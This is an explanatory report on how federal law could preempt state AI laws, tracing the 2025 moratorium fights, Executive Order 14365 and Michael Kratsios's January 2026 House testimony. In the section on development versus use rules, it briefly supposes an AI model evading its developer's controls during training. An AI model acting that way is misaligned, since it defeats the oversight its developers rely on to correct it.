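# House lawmakers' doubts about overriding state AI laws at the January 2026 Kratsios hearing

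## How federal law can override state AI laws

On 14 January 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's science adviser, told a subcommittee of the House of Representatives that 50 different sets of state rules on artificial intelligence (AI) hold back American companies. He said the White House wanted to work with Congress on a national standard that would override many of those rules. Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* reported that he did not specify what the standard would cover or when a draft would be ready. Members of both parties defended some role for the states but disagreed about how large it should be and who should set it.

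Kratsios wanted preemption, the legal term for federal law displacing state law. Preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it even when their own state's laws conflict with it. In *Federal Preemption*, a Congressional Research Service primer, Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) note that preemptive statutes already shape most major industries, including banking, air travel, medicines and car safety. Supporters of preemption usually argue for uniform rules and federal expertise, while opponents argue that states can experiment and that state legislators are closer to the voters.

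Suppose a state requires every company that trains a large AI model to report any serious safety incident to the state's attorney general within 15 days.

### Express and implied preemption

Congress can displace the 15-day rule by writing into a statute that certain state laws no longer apply. This is express preemption, and the result can turn on a few words. As Adkins and colleagues explain, courts have given some stock phrases fairly settled meanings:

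- If Congress displaces state laws "related to" AI safety, the 15-day rule almost certainly goes. The Supreme Court reads that phrase broadly, though not without limit.
- If Congress displaces only state laws on subjects that federal rules are "covering", the Court asks whether those rules largely take over the subject. A federal statute on testing models before release would probably leave incident reports alone.
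- If Congress bars state requirements "in addition to, or different than" its own, and sets a federal deadline of 30 days, the 15-day rule falls. It makes no difference that a company could satisfy both by reporting early. The Court took this view in 2012, when it struck down California's extra rules for slaughterhouses. A state rule that copied the 30 days would normally survive, and the state could even let injured people sue for damages over a breach.

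Judges can also find preemption when a federal statute doesn't mention it. One form of this implied preemption arises when federal regulation of a field is so thorough that it leaves no room for state rules, or when the federal interest in the field is dominant. Nuclear safety is the usual example, and Congress has not created a comparable regulatory system for AI.

The other form is a conflict between a particular state law and a particular federal one. Sometimes nobody can obey both, as would happen here if federal law forbade companies to disclose an incident before day 30. More often the argument is that the state law gets in the way of what Congress was trying to do. In a case from 2000, *Geier v. American Honda*, federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several restraint systems so that airbags would come in gradually. The Supreme Court held that an injured driver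 could not sue under state law over the lack of an airbag, because such suits would have taken that choice away. In 2011 it allowed a similar suit over a rear seatbelt because the carmaker's choice was not an important federal aim in that case. A court considering the 15-day rule would therefore ask why Congress picked 30 days. The state deadline would defeat Congress's purpose if the 30 days were meant to spare companies from reporting before they understood what had gone wrong, but not if Congress only wanted to make sure that reports arrived.

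These cases are hard to predict. The Court has often presumed that Congress does not mean to displace state laws on matters such as health and safety unless it makes that purpose clear. But it has applied this presumption inconsistently, and in 2016 it suggested that the presumption does not apply when a statute contains an express preemption clause. Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch would stop striking down state laws merely for obstructing federal purposes. Supporters and opponents of a state law therefore have good reason to fight over the exact wording of a federal bill.

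### Floors, ceilings, exemptions and moratoriums

Most of that fight is about how much power to leave the states. The table shows what would happen to the state's 15-day rule under four possible federal laws. The first three would require AI incidents to be reported to a federal agency within 30 days, and the fourth would create no federal reporting duty.

| What Congress enacts | The state's 15-day rule | What a company must do |
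| --- | --- | --- |
| A federal floor: 30 days is a national minimum, and states may keep or pass stricter rules | Survives | Report to the state by day 15 and to the federal agency by day 30 |
| A federal ceiling: 30 days, and no state may demand more | Falls | Report to the federal agency by day 30 |
| A federal ceiling with an exemption for child safety laws | Falls, except perhaps for incidents that harm children | Report to the federal agency, and possibly to the state where children are involved |
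| A moratorium with no federal rules: for ten years no state may make or enforce AI laws | Stays on the books, but the state cannot enforce it for ten years | Nothing |

An exemption, also called a carve-out or savings clause, leaves named kinds of state law in force. In Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, Trump asked his advisers for a draft bill that would not displace state laws on child safety, most matters of AI computing and data-center infrastructure, or a state government's own purchase and use of AI (*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Federal Register, 2025). As written, the 15-day rule fits none of these categories, though a determined legislature could rewrite it to fit one. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, calls the child-safety category broad and poorly defined in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive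 Order* (2025), and thinks states could recast many of the laws the White House most dislikes to fit it. A broader exemption would make the national standard less uniform.

Federal law could also distinguish rules on how companies build and test AI models from rules on how people and businesses use them. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) describes a draft bill that would displace, for three years, state regulation aimed specifically at model development. It would not displace rules on deployment and use or laws that apply to everyone. The 15-day rule covers reports about both development, such as a model that evaded its developer's controls during training, and use, such as a chatbot that gave a customer dangerous medical advice, so a court might have to split the rule in two.

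An exemption in a federal statute does not always protect state law from preemption. The car safety statute in the airbag case had a clause preserving liability under state common law, but the Supreme Court still held that the suit was impliedly preempted.

A national standard replaces state rules with federal ones, so a company still has to report its incidents, while a moratorium may replace them with nothing. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, considers the moratorium that the House passed in 2025 unprecedented because it would have displaced so broad a class of state law without any federal policy in return. Congress has used preemption to deregulate before, as in 1978, when it barred states from regulating airline prices, routes and services while cutting back its own rules. But that left state laws on airport zoning, pilot licensing and damaged luggage untouched. Bullock also argues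 that once state rules are gone, Congress has less reason to write federal ones. The case for a moratorium, part of which Bullock accepts, is that rules that come too early can lock a young technology into a bad path, and that a polarized Congress may not manage to correct state laws one at a time.

In 2018 the Supreme Court explained that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to states. A clause beginning "no State shall enact or enforce" is therefore valid only if the best reading is that it gives private parties a right or places a duty on them. The airline clause meets this test because it gives airlines a federal right to set fares free of state control. For a moratorium on state AI laws to be valid, courts would presumably have to read it as giving companies a temporary right to build and sell AI without state AI rules.

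### What a president can do without Congress

A president cannot override state AI laws by executive order. An executive order instructs federal officials, and displacing state regulation is Congress's job, as Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025) noted the day after Trump signed the December 2025 order. The 15-day rule would have bound companies after the signing just as it had before. A president can, however, make such a rule costly or risky for the state to keep.

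One way is for the Justice Department to sue and ask a federal court to strike the rule down, but it needs a legal ground. If no federal statute or regulation conflicts with the rule, the government has to rely on the Constitution. The favorite theory is that states may not burden interstate commerce too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. In *Legal Obstacles*, Bullock rates this theory weak against the best-known state AI laws. In a 2023 case about pork, the Supreme Court held that a state law generally survives such a challenge unless it deliberately favors the state's own businesses over out-of-state ones. The 15-day rule treats every company alike, but a version that exempted companies based in the state would probably fail.

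Federal agencies can also try to make grants conditional on a state's dropping its AI laws or agreeing not to enforce them. The December 2025 order pointed agencies toward discretionary grants and toward the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet access. A state could then keep the 15-day rule and risk the grant, or suspend the rule and take the money. It is uncertain whether agencies may add such conditions without permission from Congress. In November 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island threw out the Transportation Department's attempt to tie its grants to cooperation on immigration enforcement. States would have a harder time challenging conditions on BEAD money, because under that program's statute courts can rarely overturn the agency's decisions. Bullock argues that even a threat that would fail in court might work if it holds up the money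 for years. The threat would also put more pressure on smaller conservative states with large rural populations, which need the broadband money, than on California and New York, which can afford to lose it.

The president can also direct agencies to make rules or issue legal opinions. A federal regulation can displace state law, but only if Congress gave the agency power over the subject. Tech Policy Press' *Why Trump's AI EO Will Be DOA in Court* says Congress must delegate that power clearly. Trump told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, which in theory might replace the 15-day rule. But the commission's governing statute concerns telecommunications, and Bullock cites a supporter of preemption, Lawrence Spiwak, who thinks it "highly unlikely" that the commission would succeed. Trump also asked the Federal Trade Commission for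 a policy statement arguing that some state AI laws conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Such a statement generally does not displace state law by itself, though a company fighting a state rule could cite it in court.

### Two routes through the Senate

A lasting override therefore needs a statute, which is harder to pass in the Senate than in the House. An ordinary bill needs only a simple majority on the final vote, but a minority of senators can block that vote by refusing to end debate (a filibuster), and overcoming them takes 60 of the 100 senators. In *AI Federalism*, written in November 2025, Bullock said Republicans needed seven Democratic votes to reach 60. Attaching preemption to a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defense bill, makes it more awkward to vote no, but the bill still needs 60 votes. Democrats whose own states have AI laws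 would want something in exchange for giving them up, which is the main reason a moratorium on its own has poor prospects in the Senate.

The alternative is budget reconciliation, a special procedure for bills on taxes, spending and debt. The Senate limits debate on these bills, so the majority party can pass them alone with a simple majority. But under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or that changes them only as a side effect of some other policy. Keeping the provision then takes 60 votes again. A provision that only cancels the 15-day rule would be open to this objection because it changes neither spending nor revenue.

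Republicans tried to pass the 2025 moratorium through reconciliation, which needs no Democratic votes, and ended up tying it to $500 million in new BEAD funding. Only states that took some of the new money would have put their broadband funds at risk by regulating AI. A state that declined it could have kept enforcing its 15-day rule. Reconciliation therefore seems able to produce agreements with willing states, which fall well short of a national standard. The Senate removed even this limited version from the bill.

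### Kratsios, Obernolte and the two House committees

Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president and coordinates science and technology work across the government but does not regulate companies. In *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2026), a record of the hearing, he calls the office "the hub" that brings agencies together when a technology such as farm drones falls under several of them. He was the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term and has also worked as a technology investor. In the December 2025 order, Trump assigned him and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, to write the draft bill to override state AI laws. Their draft has no legal force unless Congress enacts it.

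Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired the hearing as head of the House Science Committee's Subcommittee on Research and Technology. In the previous Congress, he and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, led a bipartisan House task force on AI, whose December 2024 report had a chapter on preemption. He and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsor the draft with the three-year limit.

His committee shares control of the subject because the House assigns bills to committees by what they regulate. The Science Committee oversees federal research and technical standards, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Energy and Commerce Committee handles interstate commerce and consumer protection. A bill with a 30-day reporting duty could easily involve both committees. The duty on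 companies and the clause overriding stricter state deadlines concern commerce, but if the reports go to the center, its new task falls under the Science Committee.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that in July 2026 the House sent a bill by Obernolte and Trahan on federal oversight of the most capable AI models to Energy and Commerce, and additionally to Science, with each committee to consider the parts within its jurisdiction. The members who questioned Kratsios in January could thus expect a say over how the government tests AI models, while the decision about overriding state law would lie mainly with Energy and Commerce.

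## 2025: two failed attempts in Congress and an executive order

On 11 May 2025, Republican staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee published language for President Trump's tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI regulations for ten years, according to IAPP's *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement*. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, floated the idea at a hearing the same month. Some prominent technology leaders welcomed it, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*.

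### The House moratorium

The moratorium was section 43201 of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, reproduces its text. Until 2035, ten years after enactment, no state or local government could have enforced any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, though legislatures could still have passed such laws.

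The provision's definitions were broad. An automated decision system meant any process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI whose score, classification or recommendation materially influences or replaces a human decision. That would seem to include an ordinary credit score. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* reported that the provision would cover new AI laws on hiring, housing and government benefits, and that about 1,000 AI bills were enacted or pending in states and localities.

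Two kinds of state law would have stayed enforceable. One was law that helps AI along, and it had to pass three tests together:

- Its primary purpose and effect had to be removing legal obstacles to AI or streamlining procedures such as permits and procurement.
- It could not impose design, documentation, liability or other substantive requirements on AI, unless federal law imposed them too or a general law imposed them equally on comparable systems without AI.
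- Any fee had to be reasonable, based on cost and the same for comparable systems.

The drafters apparently meant the second test to spare general laws, such as a ban on fraud. But a fraud statute does not have the purpose of helping AI, so it fails the first test if that test is read literally. Whether a state could still have enforced the statute against AI would have depended on whether a court thought that a state "regulates" AI when it applies an existing law to a chatbot.

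The other exemption covered any provision that carried a criminal penalty. A state could therefore have enforced a 15-day deadline for reporting AI incidents by making late reporting a crime, but not by imposing a civil fine, even though the measure was meant to reduce the burden on companies.

Supporters mainly argued that AI rules should be uniform nationwide. "AI doesn't understand state borders," said Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, who told Fortune (2025) that the country could not have a patchwork of 50 states and that the Constitution gives the federal government authority over interstate commerce. Moreno was less sure that the ban could get through Senate procedure, and he had reason for doubt. Section 43201 also gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its own computer systems with commercial AI, but that money did not depend on what the states did. Removing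 the moratorium would therefore not have changed the spending, and the Byrd rule keeps provisions with no effect on the budget out of budget bills.

The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. The bill also covered taxes, Medicaid and immigration, so the vote is poor evidence of what the House thought about AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted yes, said in June that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no because of it, which would have been enough to defeat the bill.

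### The Senate version and the broadband money

Cruz dealt with the Byrd rule by turning the ban into a condition on federal money. His committee released its text on 5 June, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The text would have added $500 million to the broadband program BEAD and let states spend BEAD money on infrastructure for AI. States that enforced AI regulations would have lost access to the funds (Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation*). The text kept the ten-year period and the exemption for laws that assist AI companies.

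He then revised the text to satisfy the Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, a nonpartisan official who advises on whether a provision belongs in a budget bill. Axios' *AI moratorium rebranded temporary pause* (2025) reported that the new text called the moratorium a "temporary pause". MacDonough ruled that the revised provision did not violate the Byrd rule.

People disagreed about how much money was now at stake. Cruz said that the conditions applied only to the new $500 million. Critics of the text, in an analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, replied that this was wrong, and traced how the conditions could spread:

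- The federal government had already committed $42.45 billion in BEAD funds to the states.
- The bill would let the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, cancel those commitments.
- When the agency committed the money again, the new AI conditions would come with it.

On that reading, an appropriation equal to 1.2% of the program would have put all of it at risk. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group opposed to the moratorium, made the same argument to Axios. Arnold and Bullock (2025), both of LawAI, also concluded that the plain text would affect all $42.45 billion. They thought a court would most likely agree, though this was not certain, and that this reading raised a Byrd rule problem on which MacDonough had apparently not yet ruled. The doubt itself was damaging because a governor could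 easily give up a share of $500 million nationwide to keep the state's AI laws, but few governors could risk a broadband network they had already planned.

The opposition was large, and much of it was Republican. Forty state attorneys general wrote to Congress in May, and a bipartisan group of 260 state legislators followed in June. Republican legislators from Montana, Ohio and Wisconsin took part in a press conference against the measure (Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*). Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, led a letter from a majority of the Republican governors. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, counted 17 governors and noted that the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress both opposed the measure (Senate Commerce Committee's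 *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). Parents whose children had died also urged lawmakers to remove the provision.

Kratsios, David Sacks, Microsoft and Meta supported the proposed override of state AI laws, which was a top priority for the two companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Supporters argued that American companies could not keep pace with China while complying with different rules in each state. By the January 2026 hearing, Kratsios had already backed an override that Congress rejected.

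### The Blackburn-Cruz compromise

Republican senators Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Josh Hawley of Missouri had come out against the moratorium by June. Republicans held 53 seats, so if all 47 senators on the Democratic side joined those three in voting to strike it, the vote would be tied 50-50 and the amendment would fail. One more Republican vote would be enough to remove the moratorium, so a deal with Blackburn would give Cruz some margin. After one committee hearing, a reporter watched Cruz and Blackburn go into a side room for about 20 minutes (Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding*).

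At the end of June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium from ten years to five and to exempt state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, image or likeness, as Axios' *Blackburn, Cruz reach AI pause deal* (2025) reported. The deal also exempted laws against deceptive practices. Blackburn, whose state is home to the country music industry, said she was glad to protect the progress "states like Tennessee" had made for children and creators. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it a "pragmatic compromise", according to CFO Dive.

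States could enforce the exempted laws only if those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*). A law requiring chatbots to check their users' ages, for example, is a child-safety law, but it also burdens AI in particular, and a company could have argued in court that the burden was disproportionate. States would have needed years of such cases to learn which laws the exemptions protected.

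Cantwell said that the deal "does nothing to protect kids or consumers" and would give Meta and TikTok a way out of lawsuits brought by parents, school districts and states (Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*). Supporters of the deal worried that exemptions would multiply. *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argues that writing specific exemptions sounds smart but invites every interest to ask for another, until the fight over the list stops anything from passing. This concern was fair, since each exemption that won over a skeptical Republican took away some of the uniformity the bill was meant to create.

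Blackburn dropped the deal on the night of 30 June, calling the language "not acceptable". In a statement reported by Hendrix in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (2025), she said Congress should not block state protections until it had passed federal ones, and she named the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law. These laws would themselves override state law, so she was objecting to giving up state rules before there was anything to replace them, not to preemption as such. A five-year pause with more exemptions did not meet that objection. Cruz blamed outside interests for the collapse and told the Senate that Trump had supported the agreement (Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*).

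### What the 99-1 vote shows

Blackburn then joined Cantwell in offering an amendment to delete the section, and the Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1 at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who had announced two days earlier that he would not run again, cast the only vote against it. The Senate Daily Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025) lists the vote among the overnight amendments on Medicaid, school vouchers and clean energy. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) shows that the amendment struck the entire section on "support for artificial intelligence", so it also removed the $500 million in new broadband money.

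Blackburn later overstated the result in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, describing it as near-unanimous support in Congress for keeping state safeguards. Cruz, who wrote the provision, was one of the 99 who voted to remove it. Before the vote, he suggested adopting the amendment by voice, which would have left no record of how each senator voted, but Blackburn asked for a recorded vote, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). By then the provision had lost the support it needed, so a senator who favored it would have gained nothing by voting to keep it and would have had to explain the vote to a governor or attorney general at home.

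The Senate did not take a position on the compromise either. LegiPlex, a legislative tracker, shows that Cruz formally proposed it on the floor in Blackburn's name, but the press gallery's log has no vote on it. Cruz said that it would have passed easily (Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025)). It might have, since Blackburn's support left only two declared Republican opponents. But The Hill reported that it was unclear whether the deal would satisfy Johnson and Hawley (*GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban*), and other Republicans had not declared a position.

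Nearly every supporter of the moratorium still chose to abandon it rather than defend it on the record, which suggests that they thought it was unpopular with their voters. Axios reports that Republican senators resisted it because they thought their own states had valuable AI laws and did not want to put broadband grants at risk. Neither reason rules out a national standard with real federal protections. Even Cantwell, celebrating the vote, said that it would allow Congress to work on "a new federal framework" for AI. The vote is therefore good evidence of opposition to a moratorium with few federal rules in its place, but weak evidence of how senators would vote on other proposals.

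The Senate passed the rest of the bill at noon that day, 51-50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. The House accepted the Senate's version on 3 July, and the bill became law on 4 July without the moratorium. Only the version the House first passed had contained it, although the Consortium of Social Science Associations, which lobbies for research funding, wrote in its summary of the January 2026 hearing that the moratorium passed as part of the budget bill.

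### The defense bill

Republican leaders tried again in November through the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress has passed this defense bill every year for more than six decades, so members try to attach other measures to it. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said in mid-November that Republicans were considering using it to override state AI laws. Cruz and Sacks also wanted Congress to act.

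Trump endorsed the plan on social media on 18 November, asking Congress to put a single federal standard in the defense bill or pass it separately. He argued that investment in AI was driving the economy and that state overregulation threatened it. He also said that some states were trying to force "woke" ideology into AI models, and that China would catch up if American companies had to follow 50 sets of rules. He added that a federal standard could protect children and prevent censorship. Both issues had worried conservatives who opposed the moratorium.

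The defense bill was not subject to the Byrd rule, but it needed 60 votes in the Senate, and the leaders of both parties on the Armed Services committees negotiate its final text. No agreed text for the new standard became public, so nobody outside the talks could check whether it would protect what Trump had promised to protect.

Many of the same Republicans objected. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis called the idea a subsidy to large technology companies and warned that it would stop states from acting on predatory apps aimed at children, intellectual property violations, and data centers' use of power and water. Sanders asked Congress to drop the plan, and Hawley opposed it in the Senate.

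On 25 November, 36 attorneys general from both parties wrote to the leaders of the House and Senate. They described harms their offices see through complaints and investigations: scams that use AI-generated voices and images, and chatbots that draw children and vulnerable adults into dangerous conversations. They argued that if Congress rushed through a broad override of state laws and wrote no rules of its own, nobody would be able to respond when the next harm appeared. Blackburn had given a similar reason in July. The letter later went into the record of the January hearing.

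On 2 December, Scalise gave up on adding the override to the defense bill. He said that the bill was not the best place for it and that Republicans would look for another. The negotiators' final text, published five days later, did not include AI preemption. A lack of votes was probably a bigger reason than the one Scalise gave. Republicans needed Democrats to reach 60 votes in the Senate and could not rely on all of their own members, so insisting on the override would have endangered a bill that sets military pay and weapons programs. The override's supporters had hoped that the bill was too important to fail, but the negotiators treated its importance as a reason to keep a disputed measure out.

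### The December 2025 order

Trump then acted without Congress. On 8 December he announced that he would sign an order that week, writing that no company could be expected to get 50 approvals every time it wanted to do something. He signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. A draft had leaked in November, during the talks over the defense bill.

In the order's opening section, as published in the Federal Register, Trump gives three reasons for acting against state laws. He says fifty different regimes make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. He also says that some states make companies build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders and so interfere with interstate commerce. The only example he names is a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment of protected groups by automated systems. He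 says it "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal outcomes.

The order sets a policy of keeping American "dominance" in AI through "a minimally burdensome national policy framework". It then gives out seven tasks.

| Who must act | Task | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attorney General | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws | 30 days after signing: 10 January 2026 |
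| Secretary of Commerce | Publish an evaluation that identifies "onerous" state AI laws | 90 days after signing: 11 March 2026 |
| Secretary of Commerce | Issue a notice setting AI conditions on remaining BEAD money | 90 days after signing: 11 March 2026 |
| All departments and agencies | Review whether they may put similar conditions on discretionary grants | None |
| Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission | Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce identifies the onerous laws |
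| Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Issue a policy statement on state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs | 90 days after signing: 11 March 2026 |
| David Sacks and Michael Kratsios | Prepare a legislative recommendation | None |

The "sole responsibility" of the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force is to challenge state AI laws. It may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt the law, or that the law is otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment. The task force must consult Sacks, Kratsios, the president's economic adviser and the White House counsel about which laws to challenge.

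Much of the rest depends on the Commerce Department's list. The order defines "onerous" only as conflicting with the policy of minimal burdens, but it requires the list to cover two categories: laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs, and laws that may compel companies to disclose or report information in a way that violates the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. A 15-day deadline for incident reports could fall into the second category if Commerce decided that the reports were unconstitutional compelled speech. The order also lets the department name state laws that promote innovation.

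Under the order, states with laws on the list are to become ineligible for BEAD's "non-deployment funds", the money left over once a state has paid to build its networks, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Much of this money exists because Lutnick issued new rules in June 2025 that pushed states toward cheaper broadband projects. At the time, Cantwell called those rules and the moratorium a "one-two punch". The order's threat is narrower than the one critics found in Cruz's text, since it leaves the construction money alone. But Trump was asking an agency to attach AI conditions to BEAD money after the Senate had refused to do so, and whether the agency could legally do this was still unresolved going into 2026.

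For other grants, agencies are to consider requiring states without a conflicting AI law not to pass one, and requiring states that already have such a law to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while they receive the money.

The Federal Communications Commission has to wait for the Commerce Department's list. If the list appeared on the last permitted day, the commission's chairman would have until 9 June 2026 to open the proceeding. The commission could still decide against adopting a standard.

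The order's assignment to the Federal Trade Commission rests on an unusual reading of the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Suppose a state forbids a hiring model to produce different results for different groups, and the company adjusts the model's scores to comply. Under the order's theory, the adjusted scores give customers false information, so the state is requiring deception that federal law forbids. The argument works only if the original scores were accurate in the relevant sense, which the two sides in a discrimination case often dispute.

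Kratsios came before Congress because of the last task, preparing a recommendation with Sacks. The recommendation may not propose preempting "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety, AI computing and data center infrastructure, or a state's own purchase and use of AI. The infrastructure exemption does not cover "generally applicable permitting reforms", and a fourth exemption covers "other topics as shall be determined".

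The leaked draft had no such list, so the autumn's objections may have had some effect. The last item leaves room for further bargaining, although the order does not specify who decides. The list would have disappointed the Republicans who fought the moratorium for two reasons. It does not exempt laws on a person's voice or likeness, an exemption Blackburn had obtained in June, even though Trump writes in the opening section that the national framework should respect copyright. It also limits only the legislative recommendation, so nothing in the order stops Commerce from listing a state's child-safety law as onerous, or the task force from suing over it.

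When Kratsios testified on 14 January, only the deadline for the task force had passed. Commerce had eight weeks left to publish its list, and Trump had set no date for the recommendation members wanted to hear about.

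## The hearing of 14 January 2026

Overriding state law was not on the agenda when Kratsios testified. The House Science Committee's charter for the hearing, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), gave the purpose as examining the AI Action Plan, the strategy that the White House published in July 2025, and preparing bills on federal AI policy. None of the charter's five questions concerned the states. In his written testimony of the same title (2026), Kratsios, the only witness, asked Congress to help give companies "regulatory clarity and certainty" but did not mention preemption, state laws or the December 2025 order.

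This was Kratsios's first appearance in Congress since Trump signed the order, however, and eight of the 22 members who questioned him raised preemption or the order themselves. Much of the roughly two-hour session went to other subjects, according to Scientific American's *The White House Wants an AI Fast Lane* and Government Executive's *Democrats question White House tech lead* (2026). These included cuts at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and federal contracts for Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that had produced sexualized images of children. Members of both parties also asked about exports of advanced chips to China.

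### Lofgren's objection and Obernolte's two lanes

Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the full Science Committee, attacked the order in her opening statement. She called it unconstitutional because it lets the administration, rather than Congress or the state legislatures, decide which state laws are too burdensome and redirect billions of dollars in broadband money on that basis. She did not name a clause of the Constitution. Her objection applies better to the funding threat than to the rest of the order, since a president may tell the Justice Department to sue, but Congress sets the conditions states must meet to receive federal grants.

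Lofgren said that she was not there to defend every state AI law, and she went further on this point aloud than in her prepared statement (2026), also titled *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*. She had written that California's governor vetoed some bills because they "were not appropriate". At the hearing, she said that some had gone "beyond the scope of what a state should do" and that California's members of Congress had supported the vetoes. She also skipped a sentence that urged states to experiment until a federal framework exists. Her remaining objection was mostly to the timing, because she thought Congress should not stop states from protecting their citizens while it passes no legislation of its own. The previous summer, Blackburn, a conservative Republican, had given much the same reason for abandoning her deal with Cruz.

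Obernolte, who as chairman asked the first questions, called Lofgren's points "excellent" and turned immediately to preemption. He said nobody thinks states should have no part in regulating AI. He described a federal lane and a state lane. Congress would act first, using its constitutional power over interstate commerce to define the subjects that only the federal government may regulate. Outside those "guardrails", states would be free to experiment.

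Companies sell nearly every commercial AI product across state lines, so Congress could use its power over interstate commerce to claim authority over almost all AI regulation. How much it leaves to the states is therefore a political choice, and Obernolte asked Kratsios what choice the administration would make.

Kratsios replied by tracing the idea from Trump's call for a national framework in July 2025 to the December order. He then listed the order's three named exemptions, for state laws on child safety, AI infrastructure and a state's own use of AI, and said he looked forward to working with Congress "over the next weeks and months". Kratsios had named part of what the states would keep, but Obernolte had asked what the federal government would take over. Obernolte thanked him and turned to a different question.

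Kratsios was no more precise about when the framework would come than he had been a week earlier at the Consumer Electronics Show, where he said "this year", according to WCBM's *White House continues its push to advance AI action plan*.

Kratsios's list matched the order's text in the Federal Register but left out the exception for permitting reforms and the open-ended fourth exemption. The fourth exemption would have been useful to mention to a chairman who wanted to negotiate. IAPP reported that the order would leave the three kinds of law untouched, but Kratsios and the order both applied the exemptions only to proposed legislation.

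Obernolte also said that the order contained an "explicit acknowledgement" that Congress has to act. Trump did write that his administration must work with Congress on a national standard, but he added that until one exists, it must itself act against the most onerous state laws. Route Fifty's *House hearings highlight AI divides* attributes Obernolte's remark to Kratsios, which would have made it a concession from the White House, but in the transcript that Lima-Strong published, it is part of Obernolte's question.

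Obernolte's two-lane approach and the order also start from different defaults. Under his approach, a state may require companies to report a serious AI incident within 15 days unless Congress reserves incident reports for the federal government. The order requires Kratsios and Sacks to recommend displacing every state AI law that conflicts with the national policy and is not exempt, so the 15-day rule could be displaced even if Congress never discussed incident reports.

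### The patchwork argument

Kratsios's main argument for a national standard was that different rules in every state favor the largest companies. A company has to find out what each state requires and adapt its products and paperwork, whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. He said "deep-pocketed" technology companies can afford this, while a start-up may not. He called 50 sets of rules "anti-innovation" and said he did not think anyone on the committee supported them.

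Kratsios had told senators the same thing four months earlier. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) quotes him calling preemption "something to look at closely" and reports his view that the variety of state laws gives bigger companies more power. In January he again spoke from his experience with start-ups, but he gave no example of a company that a state AI law had held back and no estimate of the cost. Microsoft and Meta had supported the 2025 moratorium, which casts some doubt on the claim that the patchwork favors them. No member challenged him on this, and Don Beyer of Virginia, the Democrat who questioned him hardest about the order, agreed that the country should avoid "chaos" among the states.

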